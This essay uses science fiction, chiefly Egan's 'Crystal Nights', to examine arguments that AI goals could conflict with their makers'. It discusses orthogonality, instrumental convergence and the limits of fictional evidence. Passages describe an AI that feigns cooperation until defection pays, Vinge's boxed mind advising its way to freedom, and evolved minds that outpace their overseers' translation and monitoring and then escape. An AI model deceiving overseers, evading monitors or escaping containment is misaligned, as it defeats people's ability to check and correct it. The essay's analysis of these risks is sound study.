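# Science Fiction as a Way of Reasoning About Artificial Minds Whose Goals Conflict With Their Makers'

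## The stories and the arguments they touch

Stories about artificial minds are older than computers. In many of them, people build a thinking machine or copy a human brain into software, then discover that the new mind wants something they do not. The two sides are in a goal conflict when their aims cannot both be fully met, and much of this fiction is about what happens as a result. One of the more careful examples is Greg Egan's short story "Crystal Nights" (2008), in which a billionaire breeds intelligent creatures inside a computer for his own purposes.

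Since the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that real AI systems could have goals that conflict with their makers'. They call the remedy alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Failure to do this is called misalignment. Some of the people who developed the argument also wrote fiction about such conflicts, and many more read it.

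### The argument in three steps

The argument begins with the claim that intelligence does not fix goals. An accountant skilled enough to find a fraud is also skilled enough to hide one, and another year of training will make her better at both. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind could in principle be as clever or as dim as you like and still have almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His deliberately silly examples include a mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that wants to calculate decimals of pi forever. He adds that an AI with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

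Bostrom argues that a mind clever enough to be dangerous need not find counting sand pointless. His argument depends on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. To show how little that skill implies about wants, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to a pinprick on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan his week flawlessly. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a system could be superb at planning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

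I think most readers will grant that the defence works only because it leaves orthogonality as a claim about which minds are possible, not about how likely they are. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He too starts from possibility, claiming that superintelligent agents (minds far more capable than any human in nearly every field) with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

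Agents with very different goals can have reasons to pursue the same means, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A woman saving for a boat and a neighbour saving for a divorce both want a raise, and both need to stay alive to earn it. Similarly, an AI that wants more decimals of pi will get more of them if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more computers. It therefore has a reason to stay in operation, to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, and to gain resources, even if it feels no greed or fear of death.

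In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) had already argued for a similar list of "drives", by which he meant tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word, and points out that people with all sorts of aims fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, though nobody feels a drive to do so.

A modest goal does not obviously keep an agent from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has just made them, but cannot be perfectly certain that it met the specification. Each check makes success slightly more probable. If the agent has nothing better to do and gives up nothing by using resources, that is reason enough to keep checking and to acquire more equipment for it. An agent without technology that makes expansion easy may find it not worth the effort, and one that lives among rivals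 of similar power faces strategic complications that, Bostrom admits, nobody yet fully understands. He also describes cases in which an agent would willingly change its own final goal, for instance to make a promise that others can trust. The argument therefore applies differently to a story with one artificial mind than to a story with a whole society of them.

The last step is that the makers may fail to specify the goals they want, or to verify that the system has them. For example, a call centre might pay its staff a bonus for short calls, hoping for efficient service, and the staff learn to hang up on difficult customers. The manager rewarded the wrong thing, and because she looks only at the daily figures, she believes things are going well.

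Instrumental convergence makes it harder to check a system's goals. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more decimals, then destroy them as soon as it expected that to yield more. Good behaviour is then weak evidence about goals, because a system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well while doing so serves that goal.

Bostrom's paper contains little more than a footnote on whether makers can specify goals. In it, he concedes that orthogonality does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. This is weak support for the step on which the argument most depends. Orthogonality allows for a capable mind with unwanted goals, and instrumental convergence describes what such a mind would have reason to do. Whether anyone will build one depends on how well engineers can set goals and check them. If they could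 do both reliably, the rest of the argument would have little practical importance.

A mind's goals also depend on how it came to exist. Bostrom argues that a mind built by competent designers will want what they chose, while one copied from a human brain may keep that person's motives, though the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. Fiction has plenty of both kinds. It also has minds that evolved, which Bostrom discusses only for space aliens. He would expect such creatures to care about food, injury and offspring, and, if they were social, perhaps about reputation and free-riders. The creatures in "Crystal Nights" evolved, so they are very different from an AI that only wants to count grains of sand.

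### The fiction since 1863

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, sent a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* is at least half a joke, but its reasoning is orderly. Butler argues that machines evolve through their usefulness to humans as animals do through natural selection, and that they are improving far faster than any animal, so humans are building their own successors. He expects people to live comfortably under the machines, as horses and dogs do under people. He describes the machines as free of jealousy and avarice, and calls the interests of the two races inseparable because machines depend on humans for repair and reproduction. Near the end, he demands the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The letter involves hardly any goal conflict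 in the modern sense, because humans lose their supremacy through dependence and nobody wishes them harm. Butler worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots), published in November 1920, robots openly revolt and overthrow humanity. They are artificial people made of chemical and biological material, with no metal in them. The word "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, as Jordan explains in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. An amateur company in Hradec Králové first staged the play on 2 January 1921, three weeks before the National Theatre in Prague, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czech word ROBOT celebrates its 100th anniversary this year* (2021).

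Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which began to appear in 1940, assume that engineers would build safety in. "Runaround" (1942) sets out his Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans, and must protect its own existence, with earlier laws taking precedence over later ones. Asimov's engineers build in self-preservation deliberately, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom argue that it would arise even if nobody designed it in.

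Vernor Vinge taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, including "True Names" (1981). By his own bibliography, he first wrote in print about the Singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He uses the term for the point at which minds greater than human drive technical progress and human models of the future stop working. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) suggests that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel this difficulty, because those who tried to extrapolate honestly ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had no confidence in Asimov's Laws because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. The three-step argument leaves out this competition, which might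 lead makers to build a dangerous system even when they know how to build a safe one.

Egan is an Australian writer of hard science fiction, in which the author sets out scientific premises and tries to keep the plot consistent with them. He told Russell Farr (1997), in *Piffle interview*, that he was born in Perth in 1961, took a degree in mathematics, and worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, before he began writing full-time in 1992. He told David Conyers in 2009 that he usually starts a story with an idea that interests him, then looks for the character and setting where it will have the most impact. In *Permutation City* (1994), the idea is that people can copy their minds into software. Such a mind is generally called an upload, though Egan often calls one a Copy. The process is new in that book, and the Copies find it traumatic. By the start of *Diaspora* (1997),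 a civilisation has lived as software for nine hundred years and considers this ordinary.

As early as 1998, Egan told Marisa O'Keeffe he worried that programmers might produce conscious software before they knew it, and make it suffer. On a page of answers on his website about his novel *Permutation City*, he says his greatest regret is how uncritically he treated the idea of letting intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse, the book's artificial universe. His story "Crystal Nights" takes up the same idea much more critically. In a review quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), Karen Burnham, a physicist and engineer who later wrote a book on Egan, said the story covered enough ground for ten stories.

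Meanwhile, the argument had drawn an audience online. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the Singularity with Vinge on an email list called Extropians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took part, later wrote about reasoning and AI risk on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for people who want to improve human reasoning and decision-making. Outsiders tend to call its regulars rationalists. They overlap with the AI safety community, the researchers, engineers and policy specialists who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, though many people in that field have never posted on the forum.

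The rationalists wrote fiction almost from the start. Yudkowsky published the novella "Three Worlds Collide" in 2009 and then a very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010–2015), whose hero applies scientific reasoning to magic. By 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was collecting stories to help with its work.

### Story, thought experiment and scenario

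In his 1993 essay, Vinge imagines you shut in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He has little doubt that, over some years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. This thought experiment tests the claim that people could keep a superhuman machine safe by locking it up. Vinge leaves out who the masters are and what they want from their prisoner because he thinks these details wouldn't change the answer. A critic should challenge the inference that the prisoner could escape, for instance by asking whether the masters have to act on the advice at all.

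A scenario is a detailed narrative of a possible future, and its author asks readers to judge whether it is plausible. To turn the same premise into a scenario, a writer would have to put back everything Vinge left out, including who built the machine, what hardware they used, why they connected it to anything, and what their competitors were doing at the time. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) includes pieces of this type from the group's AI Vignettes Project. Writers post drafts and readers point out what is unrealistic, with the aim of making each piece gradually more realistic. A vignette can succeed with a dull plot, but it fails if one event would not follow from the previous one in the world as we know it.

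A novelist also has to make readers care about the characters and give them an ending worth reaching. Egan told Russell Blackford in 2009 that even the most scrupulous science fiction writer makes choices for the sake of the story and is not attempting a sober prediction. He had earlier described his own fiction as "musing out loud" while he tries to think something through. An unlikely event therefore need not weaken a literary story, but anyone who hopes to learn about AI from the story has to work out which events follow from the premise and which the author added to serve the plot.

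Many texts are mixtures and are hard to judge, as the AI Impacts collection shows. It includes mainstream entertainment alongside the vignettes, and the compilers generally admit a work if enough of it is plausible or "correctly evocative". They also give a recommendation rating that combines realism, the power to evoke some useful intuition, and ease of reading. They call this rating very rough and probably not consistent, which is hard to avoid when the liberties that make a story easy to read may also make it less realistic.

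## Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" step by step

The British magazine *Interzone* published "Crystal Nights" in April 2008. Its main character, Daniel Cliff, made his first billion from a social network for children up to age three. He breeds his creatures in the hope that they will make him immortal and powerful. Egan (2008) tells the story from Daniel's side and gives him a reason for everything he does. Most of these reasons sound sensible when he needs them.

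### The offer to Julie Dehghani

Daniel has bought out the inventor of a new kind of processor, a crystal five centimetres square that computes with light and costs several hundred million dollars. Over dinner he offers it to Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, and asks her to use it to create conscious, human-level AI. She is tempted, but she tells him that AI is a maze and that she needs insight, which no amount of speed will supply. Daniel proposes using evolution, because it produced the only consciousness anyone knows of, and he thinks a fast enough processor could run a quicker, better aimed version of it.

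Julie replies that evolution works through failure and death. When Daniel says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, she asks what right they have to inflict any. He sees that he is losing her and turns to the race argument that if he does not do this, someone with far worse intentions will. Julie asks how the mere existence of his project would stop that person's. Daniel replies that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, and that he does not intend to be anyone's slave.

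Daniel's reply implies that he plans to win first and stop the rival afterwards. This works only if a rival is close enough to worry about and whatever he creates takes his side once it is powerful. He takes both for granted. Yet the competitors Egan describes are a man with a clever search engine, a woman who sells talking avatars of the dead to their relatives, and Julie, who goes on teaching robots to play with blocks alongside human infants. Later Daniel runs short of cash and licenses the process for making the crystals. Six months after signing the deal, he decides he cannot wait any longer, partly because the crystal is heading for the market.

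A year after the story appeared, Egan told Russell Blackford that he had been amazed to hear much the same argument from real transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human biology. In the story, he makes the argument easy to dismiss by giving Daniel no serious competitor. A reader who believes that a dangerous rival exists could accept everything Egan shows about Daniel and still want someone decent to create an artificial mind first. But that reader would still need a reason to think the mind would side with its maker.

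Daniel also promises that the creatures will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because he can select for those traits. Julie asks whether he wants supermen who wag their tails when he scratches them behind the ears, and warns that he may find "a bit of a trade-off there". Her warning is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a genius that adores its maker as well as one that counts grains of sand. She doubts that one breeding programme can produce both genius and devotion, much as a firm would struggle to find people who think originally and never contradict the boss.

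Julie takes a taxi. Daniel first thinks that she is holding out for a higher salary and will change her mind once she learns to think of her moral objections as a bargaining strategy. This is the first of several times he assumes that someone else must want what he has to offer.

### Breeding by famine

He hires Lucien Crace in Julie's place. Crace has a doctorate in breeding computer programs by mutation and selection. They build a simulated planet called Sapphire and fill it with crab-like animals, the Phites, whose bodies are made of small beads that they can see and easily rearrange. Two parents make a child by pooling their spare beads and sculpting an infant, partly by copying their own bodies. The Phites can therefore study and alter themselves long before they have anything like science.

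When one species learns to cut open a living captive from another and copy its breathing organs, Daniel orders Lucien to keep both species. Lucien erases the other ten million Phites in an instant, leaving a few thousand to repopulate the planet. Daniel feels no guilt, because he believes his extinctions are the most painless in history. He also reasons that nobody could afford a new half-billion-dollar crystal for every side branch of an evolutionary tree.

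By the end of the second year the Phites use tools, tame plants and are at least as clever as chimpanzees, but they have no language. Daniel and Lucien decide to make survival depend on planning and communication. Lucien blights the main crops, then supplies new food that the Phites can get only by solving a problem, such as a plant that is inedible until it is processed correctly. Hundreds of millions of tribes fail and starve, and Lucien's software replaces each with mutated cousins. Daniel considers changing the Phites' bodies so that starvation kills faster, but drops the idea when Lucien points out that this would shorten the period of intense motivation.

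Daniel justifies this to himself by believing that the Phites would stay fat and stupid without hunger, and that creatures below the human level suffer only in a shallow way, much as a hand jerks back from a flame before its owner feels anything. Twice in these passages he asks himself what choice he had, though Julie had suggested taking a thousand years to get it right.

### The word "grief"

One night Lucien wakes Daniel with the news that the Phites are talking. Daniel looks through an alphabetical list of their topics, where the only entry under G is "grief". He reads what they say about dead children, parents and friends, and tells Lucien there will be no more death.

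It is the most decent thing Daniel does in the story, and he suffers for it. He has accepted that he has no right to slaughter creatures as conscious as he is, or to let them die when he could prevent it. But the tribes that starved shortly before the first conversations must have had much the same brains as the tribes that took part in them, and the only change was that Daniel could now read about what they felt.

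Lucien asks how they will control the Phites if they can no longer pick which ones survive. Daniel had meant to breed them for loyalty and gratitude, but now decides to select among their ideas instead, suppressing the bad ones and helping the good ones spread. He sells his company shares and buys two more crystals, one to hold a larger population and one to run monitoring software that Lucien names the Thought Police.

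Daniel also ends reproduction, because immortal creatures that kept breeding would soon fill any number of crystals. Couples keep trying to sculpt infants from their beads but get only lifeless shapes, which Egan compares to a series of stillbirths. Daniel alters their instincts to make the urge stop sooner, but many carry on out of habit or sorrow. Some compose laments for the old ways, which the Thought Police keep from spreading. Others kill themselves. Daniel feels he has no right to stop them, but he has the software obstruct anyone who makes suicide look romantic. He keeps food scarce enough to force the Phites to farm better and to trade.

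He also uses the Phites' childlessness to motivate them to do research. If they want to reproduce again, they will have to learn the physics of the outside world and design new hardware to live in. He expects them to overtake human science in months, because they have this incentive and think millions of times faster than he does.

### Losing the language

Daniel hopes the Phites will learn to improve their own brains. The Thought Police promote the idea heavily, and the Phites succeed. The enhanced Phites then adopt a dense new language that the translation software cannot translate, even after Lucien freezes Sapphire and gives the software an entire crystal for an hour. A dozen newly hired linguists make no progress in six months.

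Daniel asks how this can happen when his team can see exactly what the Phites have done to their brains. Lucien answers that working out a language from anatomy alone is, in general, computationally infeasible. The old language had a simple structure and matched what the Phites were visibly doing. The new one is abstract, and people may have no equivalent for half its concepts. The team can't learn from the Phites who invented the boost either, because those Phites tried thousands of small changes on one another, felt the effects, and wrote down very little of what they learned.

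The third step of the argument about AI risk says that makers may be unable to check a system's goals. In Egan's story, the makers can inspect every bead in a creature's head and still cannot follow its conversation. This difficulty follows from Daniel's plan, which requires the Phites to have thoughts that he cannot have. Julie had warned him of a trade-off between brilliance and devotion, but the first trade-off he meets is between how capable the Phites are and how well he can follow them.

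Lucien suggests leaving perhaps a quarter of the population without the boost and having the Thought Police encourage the boosted to keep those neighbours informed in the old language. The Phites adopt the custom. From then on, Daniel learns most of what he knows about the boosted from what they choose to explain to their unboosted friends.

### Primo

Daniel is dissatisfied with this, so he looks for an informant. He picks a boosted Phite who has just built a computer and has joked to friends that such a machine might one day contain a world. The software names him Primo. Daniel enters Sapphire in a Phite body, makes it rain, turns a cooking pot into a flower, and explains who he is.

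Primo's second question about the Phites' history is whether Daniel stopped them from having children. Daniel says the computer had no room left, and that the alternative was many more deaths. Primo asks why he doesn't simply stop time in Sapphire until he has a bigger computer. Daniel says he needs the Phites to build it, because he is mortal and a war is coming among his people. Primo says Daniel seems to have been badly prepared for the task he set himself, and asks what was to stop Daniel's grandchildren from taking it on and whether he has no friends in his own world. Julie made much the same objections, and Daniel handles them no better this time. He ends by asking how Primo can refuse him when he gave Primo life.

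The scene ends there, with Primo silent. When Primo next appears, he is sending Daniel reports, though readers never see him agree to anything. Daniel has already revealed a good deal about his own weakness by telling Primo, in a single speech, that he can see and hear everything in Primo's world but needs Primo to make sense of it for him.

When Daniel asks the Phites for help, he has already sworn off killing them, and he relies on their feeling that they owe him something. Karen Burnham writes, in a review quoted in Vector, that he tells them he will regretfully destroy them and start again if they refuse, but Egan's text contains no such threat.

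### What the Phites want

The Phites want children. Daniel talks about this and builds his plan on it, but he never considers that they might pursue it without him. When they reach their moon, they find the controls of a real laboratory that he has set up beside the crystals in the basement of his San Francisco tower. Primo reports that the expedition has built a very fast computer in the outer world, and that it will somehow help with "the fertility problem". Daniel imagines them moving into better hardware, becoming godlike and lifting him up after them. He thinks their next task will be to repay their debt to him by learning enough human biology to make him immortal.

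He is on his way down to the basement to stand beside the machine when he hears Lucien warn him of radiation and tell him to get to the helicopter. He hesitates and stops the lift, and then there is an explosion of light and heat.

In hospital he learns that his physicists have tentatively concluded that the Phites set off something like the rapid expansion that followed the Big Bang, creating a small universe connected to ours by a tunnel. They think the Phites pulled in the crystals, the laboratory and a large amount of ordinary matter. Then the tunnel shrank until it was smaller than an atom and fell through the Earth. The Thought Police would have stopped the Phites from copying themselves out through the data link, so they took the hardware they were running on.

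Daniel has burns over sixty per cent of his body, which look like a by-product of the Phites' departure. Everything the physicists describe serves to get the Phites and their machines into the new universe, and none of it requires him to be hurt. He was in the lift because he had felt an urge to put his hand on the casing. The Phites leave no message, make no demand, and do nothing else to him or to anyone.

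That does not fully clear the Phites of blame. Primo knew that people existed outside, and Egan never says whether anyone in Sapphire considered who might be near the basement. A builder who dynamites a hillside without checking the footpath for walkers is careless, even though he has not attacked them. If the Phites were careless in the same way, they resemble the AI in Bostrom's examples, which harms people because they are in the way of its goals.

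Daniel decides that Primo has betrayed him. Primo may have lied in his reports, but Daniel doesn't consider that he may instead have been out of his depth. Lucien had already mentioned that Primo had trouble following the specialists he was eavesdropping on, and some of Daniel's own experts had looked at the particle physics and approved it. When Lucien visits, Daniel is moved that one person stayed loyal, but Lucien then resigns. Daniel asks why he worked on the project without believing in the coming war, and Lucien says that Daniel paid him extremely well. Alone again and full of painkillers, Daniel dreams of owning a universe and reflects that he will need some workers in it.

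### The case against making minds this way

Egan had made the moral argument in his own voice in March 2007, in *The Dust Theory*, his page of answers about *Permutation City*. He wrote that evolving intelligence from micro-organisms would require billions of sentient creatures to struggle and die. Our own ancestors went through this, but he thought that gave us no right to put anyone else through it. He did not object to evolving small programs for simple tasks. But breeding, assessing and killing millions of sentient ones would be "an abomination", he wrote, and an AI produced that way would have every right to despise its creators.

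Julie makes the same case at dinner, and Daniel answers that she is surely grateful to exist, whatever her ancestors endured. She replies that nobody deliberately inflicted that suffering, and that humans had no other way of coming into existence. The first point seems sound. The second is weaker than it looks, because the Phites had no other way of coming into existence either. If Julie had spent a thousand years carefully designing a mind, she would have made somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It gives Daniel some defence against complaints from the Phites who survive to be immortal, if they think their lives worth having, but none against complaints from the tribes he starved, whose lives he made short and hungry in order to produce other creatures.

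The case also depends on the Phites being able to suffer, which was the main subject of debate in the comments under Vector's round-up of reviews of the story. One commenter held that pain and pleasure evolved to steer animals too simple to know how well they were doing. The commenter argued that a program can read its own score and so needs neither, and that on Egan's reasoning anyone who plays the evolution game *Spore* is committing a crime against humanity. Others replied that the text doesn't give the Phites a score to read. They have simulated brains, and they live or die by the physics of their world. One suggested that a single line of a Phite's code might decide only whether one simulated nerve cell signals the next, and that hunger would arise from millions of such lines.

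The replies fit the story better. Egan has Lucien describe the Phites' neural anatomy, and their grief appears in conversations that nobody scripted. But the objector has a point, because Egan assumes without argument that a simulated nervous system can feel. A reader who rejects that assumption will find the famines no more objectionable than a weather simulation. A reader who is unsure about it still has reason to object to Daniel, who was also unsure and went ahead with hundreds of millions of tribes.

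### Loyalty

Besides the moral argument, there is a practical one that Daniel was foolish to expect loyalty from minds he had shaped by force. The outcome partly supports this. He starved the Phites' ancestors, took away their children, censored their laments, and then asked them for help. Publishers Weekly's review of the collection *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* calls the story "a pointed critique of technologists enthused by the idea of enslaved creations".

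However, the Phites would have reason to act as they do even if they didn't resent Daniel. They want children, and he wants to become a god. He let them have children only if they mastered real physics, and assumed that this would make them work for him. It gave them a strong reason to do the research but no reason to share the results. Employers make the same mistake when they pay for an employee's training and assume that the employee will then stay.

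Kinder treatment might therefore have changed less than Julie's argument suggests. If Daniel had raised the Phites gently and they still wanted more children than three crystals could hold, they might have left by the same route, though perhaps after warning people to leave the building. Egan runs the experiment only once, with a bad parent, so readers can't tell how much of the result is due to the parenting. Daniel also never tests the trade-off Julie predicted between brilliance and devotion, because he gives up selective killing as soon as he learns about the Phites' grief, before he tries breeding for gratitude.

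The story does show clearly how little Daniel can learn from his methods about the Phites' loyalty. They keep up the customs he encouraged and make the discoveries he hoped for until they leave. Creatures devoted to him would have behaved this way, but so would creatures who needed his laboratory for a few more hours. Egan was also cautious about the kinder version of the project. io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that creating a new kind of intelligence that is happy with its place in the world would be "an incredibly daunting prospect".

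### A universe to spare

Apart from Daniel's burns and financial losses, the goal conflict in "Crystal Nights" ends harmlessly for humanity because of one invention in the plot.

Most arguments that a misaligned AI would be deadly rely on scarcity. Bostrom's pi calculator endangers people because its computers use up matter and energy that people need. Two parties with different aims can ignore each other while there is plenty for both. When there isn't, the stronger has a reason to take what the weaker lives on, even if it bears no grudge.

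For most of the story, scarcity harms the Phites, the weaker party, in just this way. Crystals cost half a billion dollars each, so Daniel deletes species he has no room for, and later he stops births for the same reason. Once the Phites can build things in our world, they could easily become the stronger party. They are immortal, they want children, and Daniel expects them to fill the galaxy with their offspring if they ever get organised. If they had stayed, every new generation would have needed hardware, and eventually they would have wanted material that people were using.

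Egan lets them make a universe instead. They take three crystals, a laboratory and some of the surrounding matter, and after that they need nothing from us. The closed tunnel also protects them from Daniel, who could freeze their world at any time and had rewritten their instincts at least once. On Bostrom's account, almost any agent in their position would have reason to remove such a threat. Like any agent that can leave for good, they can escape it without fighting the person who controls them.

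At the hospital bed, Lucien says he thinks human physicists may be forty or fifty years behind the Phites. Once they catch up, he expects a private universe to cost about as much as a private island, so nobody will bother to fight over this one. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. Even an agent with an unlimited appetite for resources would have little use for our planet if it could easily make new universes, but it might still strip the Earth if that were easier.

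The peaceful ending depends on physics that Egan made up. Even in the story, the physicists are not sure that the Phites survived, since they may have ended up floating in a void without power. If the Phites had been unable to leave, they would have had to bargain with humans for what they needed to have children, or take it from them. The ending is therefore poor grounds for optimism about real AI systems and a poor objection to Bostrom, whose argument concerns agents that have to share a universe.

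### How reviewers read it

Burnham, whose review Vector quotes at length, wrote that the Phites find a third way and shape their own future, and that "we can't help but cheer". She also drew a theological point from the story. She thought Daniel showed what kind of person a creator would be if they had designed our world to produce intelligence and accepted all its misery as necessary. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, likewise took the story's subject to be the morality of playing god with sentient beings. The reviewer for the website Best SF, by contrast, described the Phites' reaching into the outside world as the unfolding of a nightmare.

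Reviewers disagreed most sharply about Daniel. Kimberley Lundstrom, writing for The Fix, found his dreams and flaws recognisable, and praised Egan for attending to the creator's motives when most such stories focus on the creatures' plight. A reviewer called Martin thought the characters totally implausible and later complained that Daniel ruined the story. Burnham was enthusiastic about the story but doubted that anyone so unstable would be running a billion-dollar software company.

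One commenter on Vector's page complained that the ending makes it easy to dismiss Daniel as a single madman, which makes the question of how to treat artificial minds seem to concern only madmen. The same reader had earlier described a more worrying Daniel, who starts from a seemingly reasonable position and realises his mistake only after doing unforgivable harm. The middle of the story supports the second description. Daniel does not buy a crystal for every failed species because he cannot afford to, he keeps the famines because they are working, and he hurries because others may catch up. Many sane managers have reasoned this way about smaller matters. His talk of godhood is less familiar, and Egan puts most of it in the opening and closing scenes, where readers form their judgement of him.

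The host of the discussion instead wanted to see the Phites' side, which he suspected would have shown Daniel's inhumanity more clearly. He also thought Egan glossed over how the Thought Police software nurtures writing and mathematics. Another commenter pointed out that the humans in the story understand only what the boosted Phites decide to tell them, so nobody can claim to know why Primo acted as he did. Egan's readers depend on the same reports. They can cheer the escape because the Phites turned out to want nothing more from Earth, but until the crystals vanished, readers had no better way than Daniel of knowing that.

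## What a story can and cannot prove

Egan could have left "Crystal Nights" unchanged until its last few pages and then had the Phites dismantle San Francisco for materials. Readers of that version would probably worry more about artificial minds than readers of the published one, but neither group would have better evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) named the mistake of treating invented events as if somebody had observed them. More than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard about was the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots, and he was tired of it.

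### Yudkowsky's argument

Even the most diligent science fiction writer chooses events because they make a good story, which a forecaster would have no reason to do. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, applies this to Asimov's Three Laws in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" She finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Asimov's readers watch safety rules go wrong again and again, but they learn little from this about how often such rules fail, because he chose the failures for the sake of the story.

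Yudkowsky thinks readers can't correct for this just by discounting the exciting parts, because a story doesn't assign probabilities to its events. To show what a story with probabilities would look like, he sends a hero called Bob Merkelthud into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, a black discus with 45%, and various minor possibilities with the remaining 5%. A novel written like this would be unreadable. A novelist can write an ignorant character but still has to decide what he is holding, whereas a forecaster can say that she doesn't know.

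Yudkowsky also objects that a vivid story can narrow a discussion. People who start from *The Matrix* picture robot armies and a long war, and they ask who will win. They are less likely to ask how many different kinds of mind engineers could build, or whether anyone is working on the problem. Journalists who don't believe that the future will resemble *2001* still ask him whether it will be more like *2001* or more like *A.I.*, and he thinks this does nearly as much damage as believing it would.

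He describes the damage in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. Suppose a claim as detailed as the plot of *The Matrix* starts at odds of one to 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with thirty-one digits. Raising the odds to one to four would take 98 bits of evidence, and five more bits would raise them to eight to one in favour. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to single out this claim from everything else that might happen, and anyone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that step.

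Yudkowsky's last complaint, and in his view the most serious, is that remembered fiction takes the place of fresh thought. He caught himself doing this after someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, to show that Vinge did not expect brain-computer interfaces to add much intelligence. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. He could have said instead that Vinge had chosen to write a crippled Tunç, and that this choice might or might not reflect what Vinge expected. That would have given the choice what Yudkowsky calls "an appropriate weight of evidence".

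Vinge thought about the subject for decades, so his opinion should count for something. It would count for more if he had stated it in a letter. In the story, he may have weakened Tunç because of what he believed about interfaces, or because an all-powerful character would have spoiled the plot.

The claims about authors and plots are hard to dispute, since anyone can confirm them by opening a novel. The claims about framing and lost originality concern what happens in readers' minds, and they need better evidence than the anecdotes Yudkowsky mainly relies on.

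### Good-story bias

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had already described a related distortion, which Bostrom calls good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overrate the futures that make good stories, because we have met them so often. He suggests that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it, because this would not be much fun to watch. Yet it may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots.

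As a correction, Bostrom recommends raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. People sometimes dismiss AI risk because it sounds like science fiction, and his advice only partly supports them. By his reasoning, they should give less weight to a robot war but more to disasters too undramatic for a film, such as one that is over before anyone notices it.

Bostrom suggests that the correction might raise the combined probability of human extinction and similar catastrophes. That seems doubtful. Hardly anyone makes films about a century in which engineers fix most of the faults in their machines and committees debate the rest, so the correction should make that future more probable too, and he doesn't establish which boring hypothesis should gain the most. He is cautious about the psychology, calling research on how people perceive risk an active but rather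 messy field.

His own examples are open to good-story bias too. In the same paper he imagines people telling a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It complies by turning the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question in the process. This resembles a folk tale about a careless wish, including the twist at the end. The underlying worry about badly specified goals may be sound, but a reader who takes the bias seriously should give the anecdote less weight than the worry itself.

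### Twenty likely steps

Detail makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. Imagine a novel in which an AI takes over the world by way of twenty events, each of them 90% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole plot is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₂₀ given A₁ to A₁₉) = 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12.

Each of the book's twenty events is 90% likely to follow from the ones before it, so a reader looking for a weak point will not find one. Yet the plot as a whole has only about a 12% chance of happening. If each event were 95% likely, that chance would rise to 36%, and for even odds each would have to be about 96.6% likely. Few people can make even one prediction about the future of technology with that much confidence.

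The calculation is easy to misuse, however, because you have to estimate each probability on the assumption that all the earlier events have happened. For example, a company might build an AI system to run a business, connect it to the internet, and give it a bank account. A sceptic who thinks each of these unlikely on its own and multiplies the three guesses will get far too small a number, because a company that has already decided to let an AI run a business will almost certainly give it internet access and a bank account.

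The 12% also covers only one exact route to an AI takeover. If there were five other routes, each with a 10% chance, and no two of the six could happen together, the total would be 62%. So a critic who multiplies out one novel's plot and presents the result as the risk from AI makes as bad a mistake as a reader who believes the novel.

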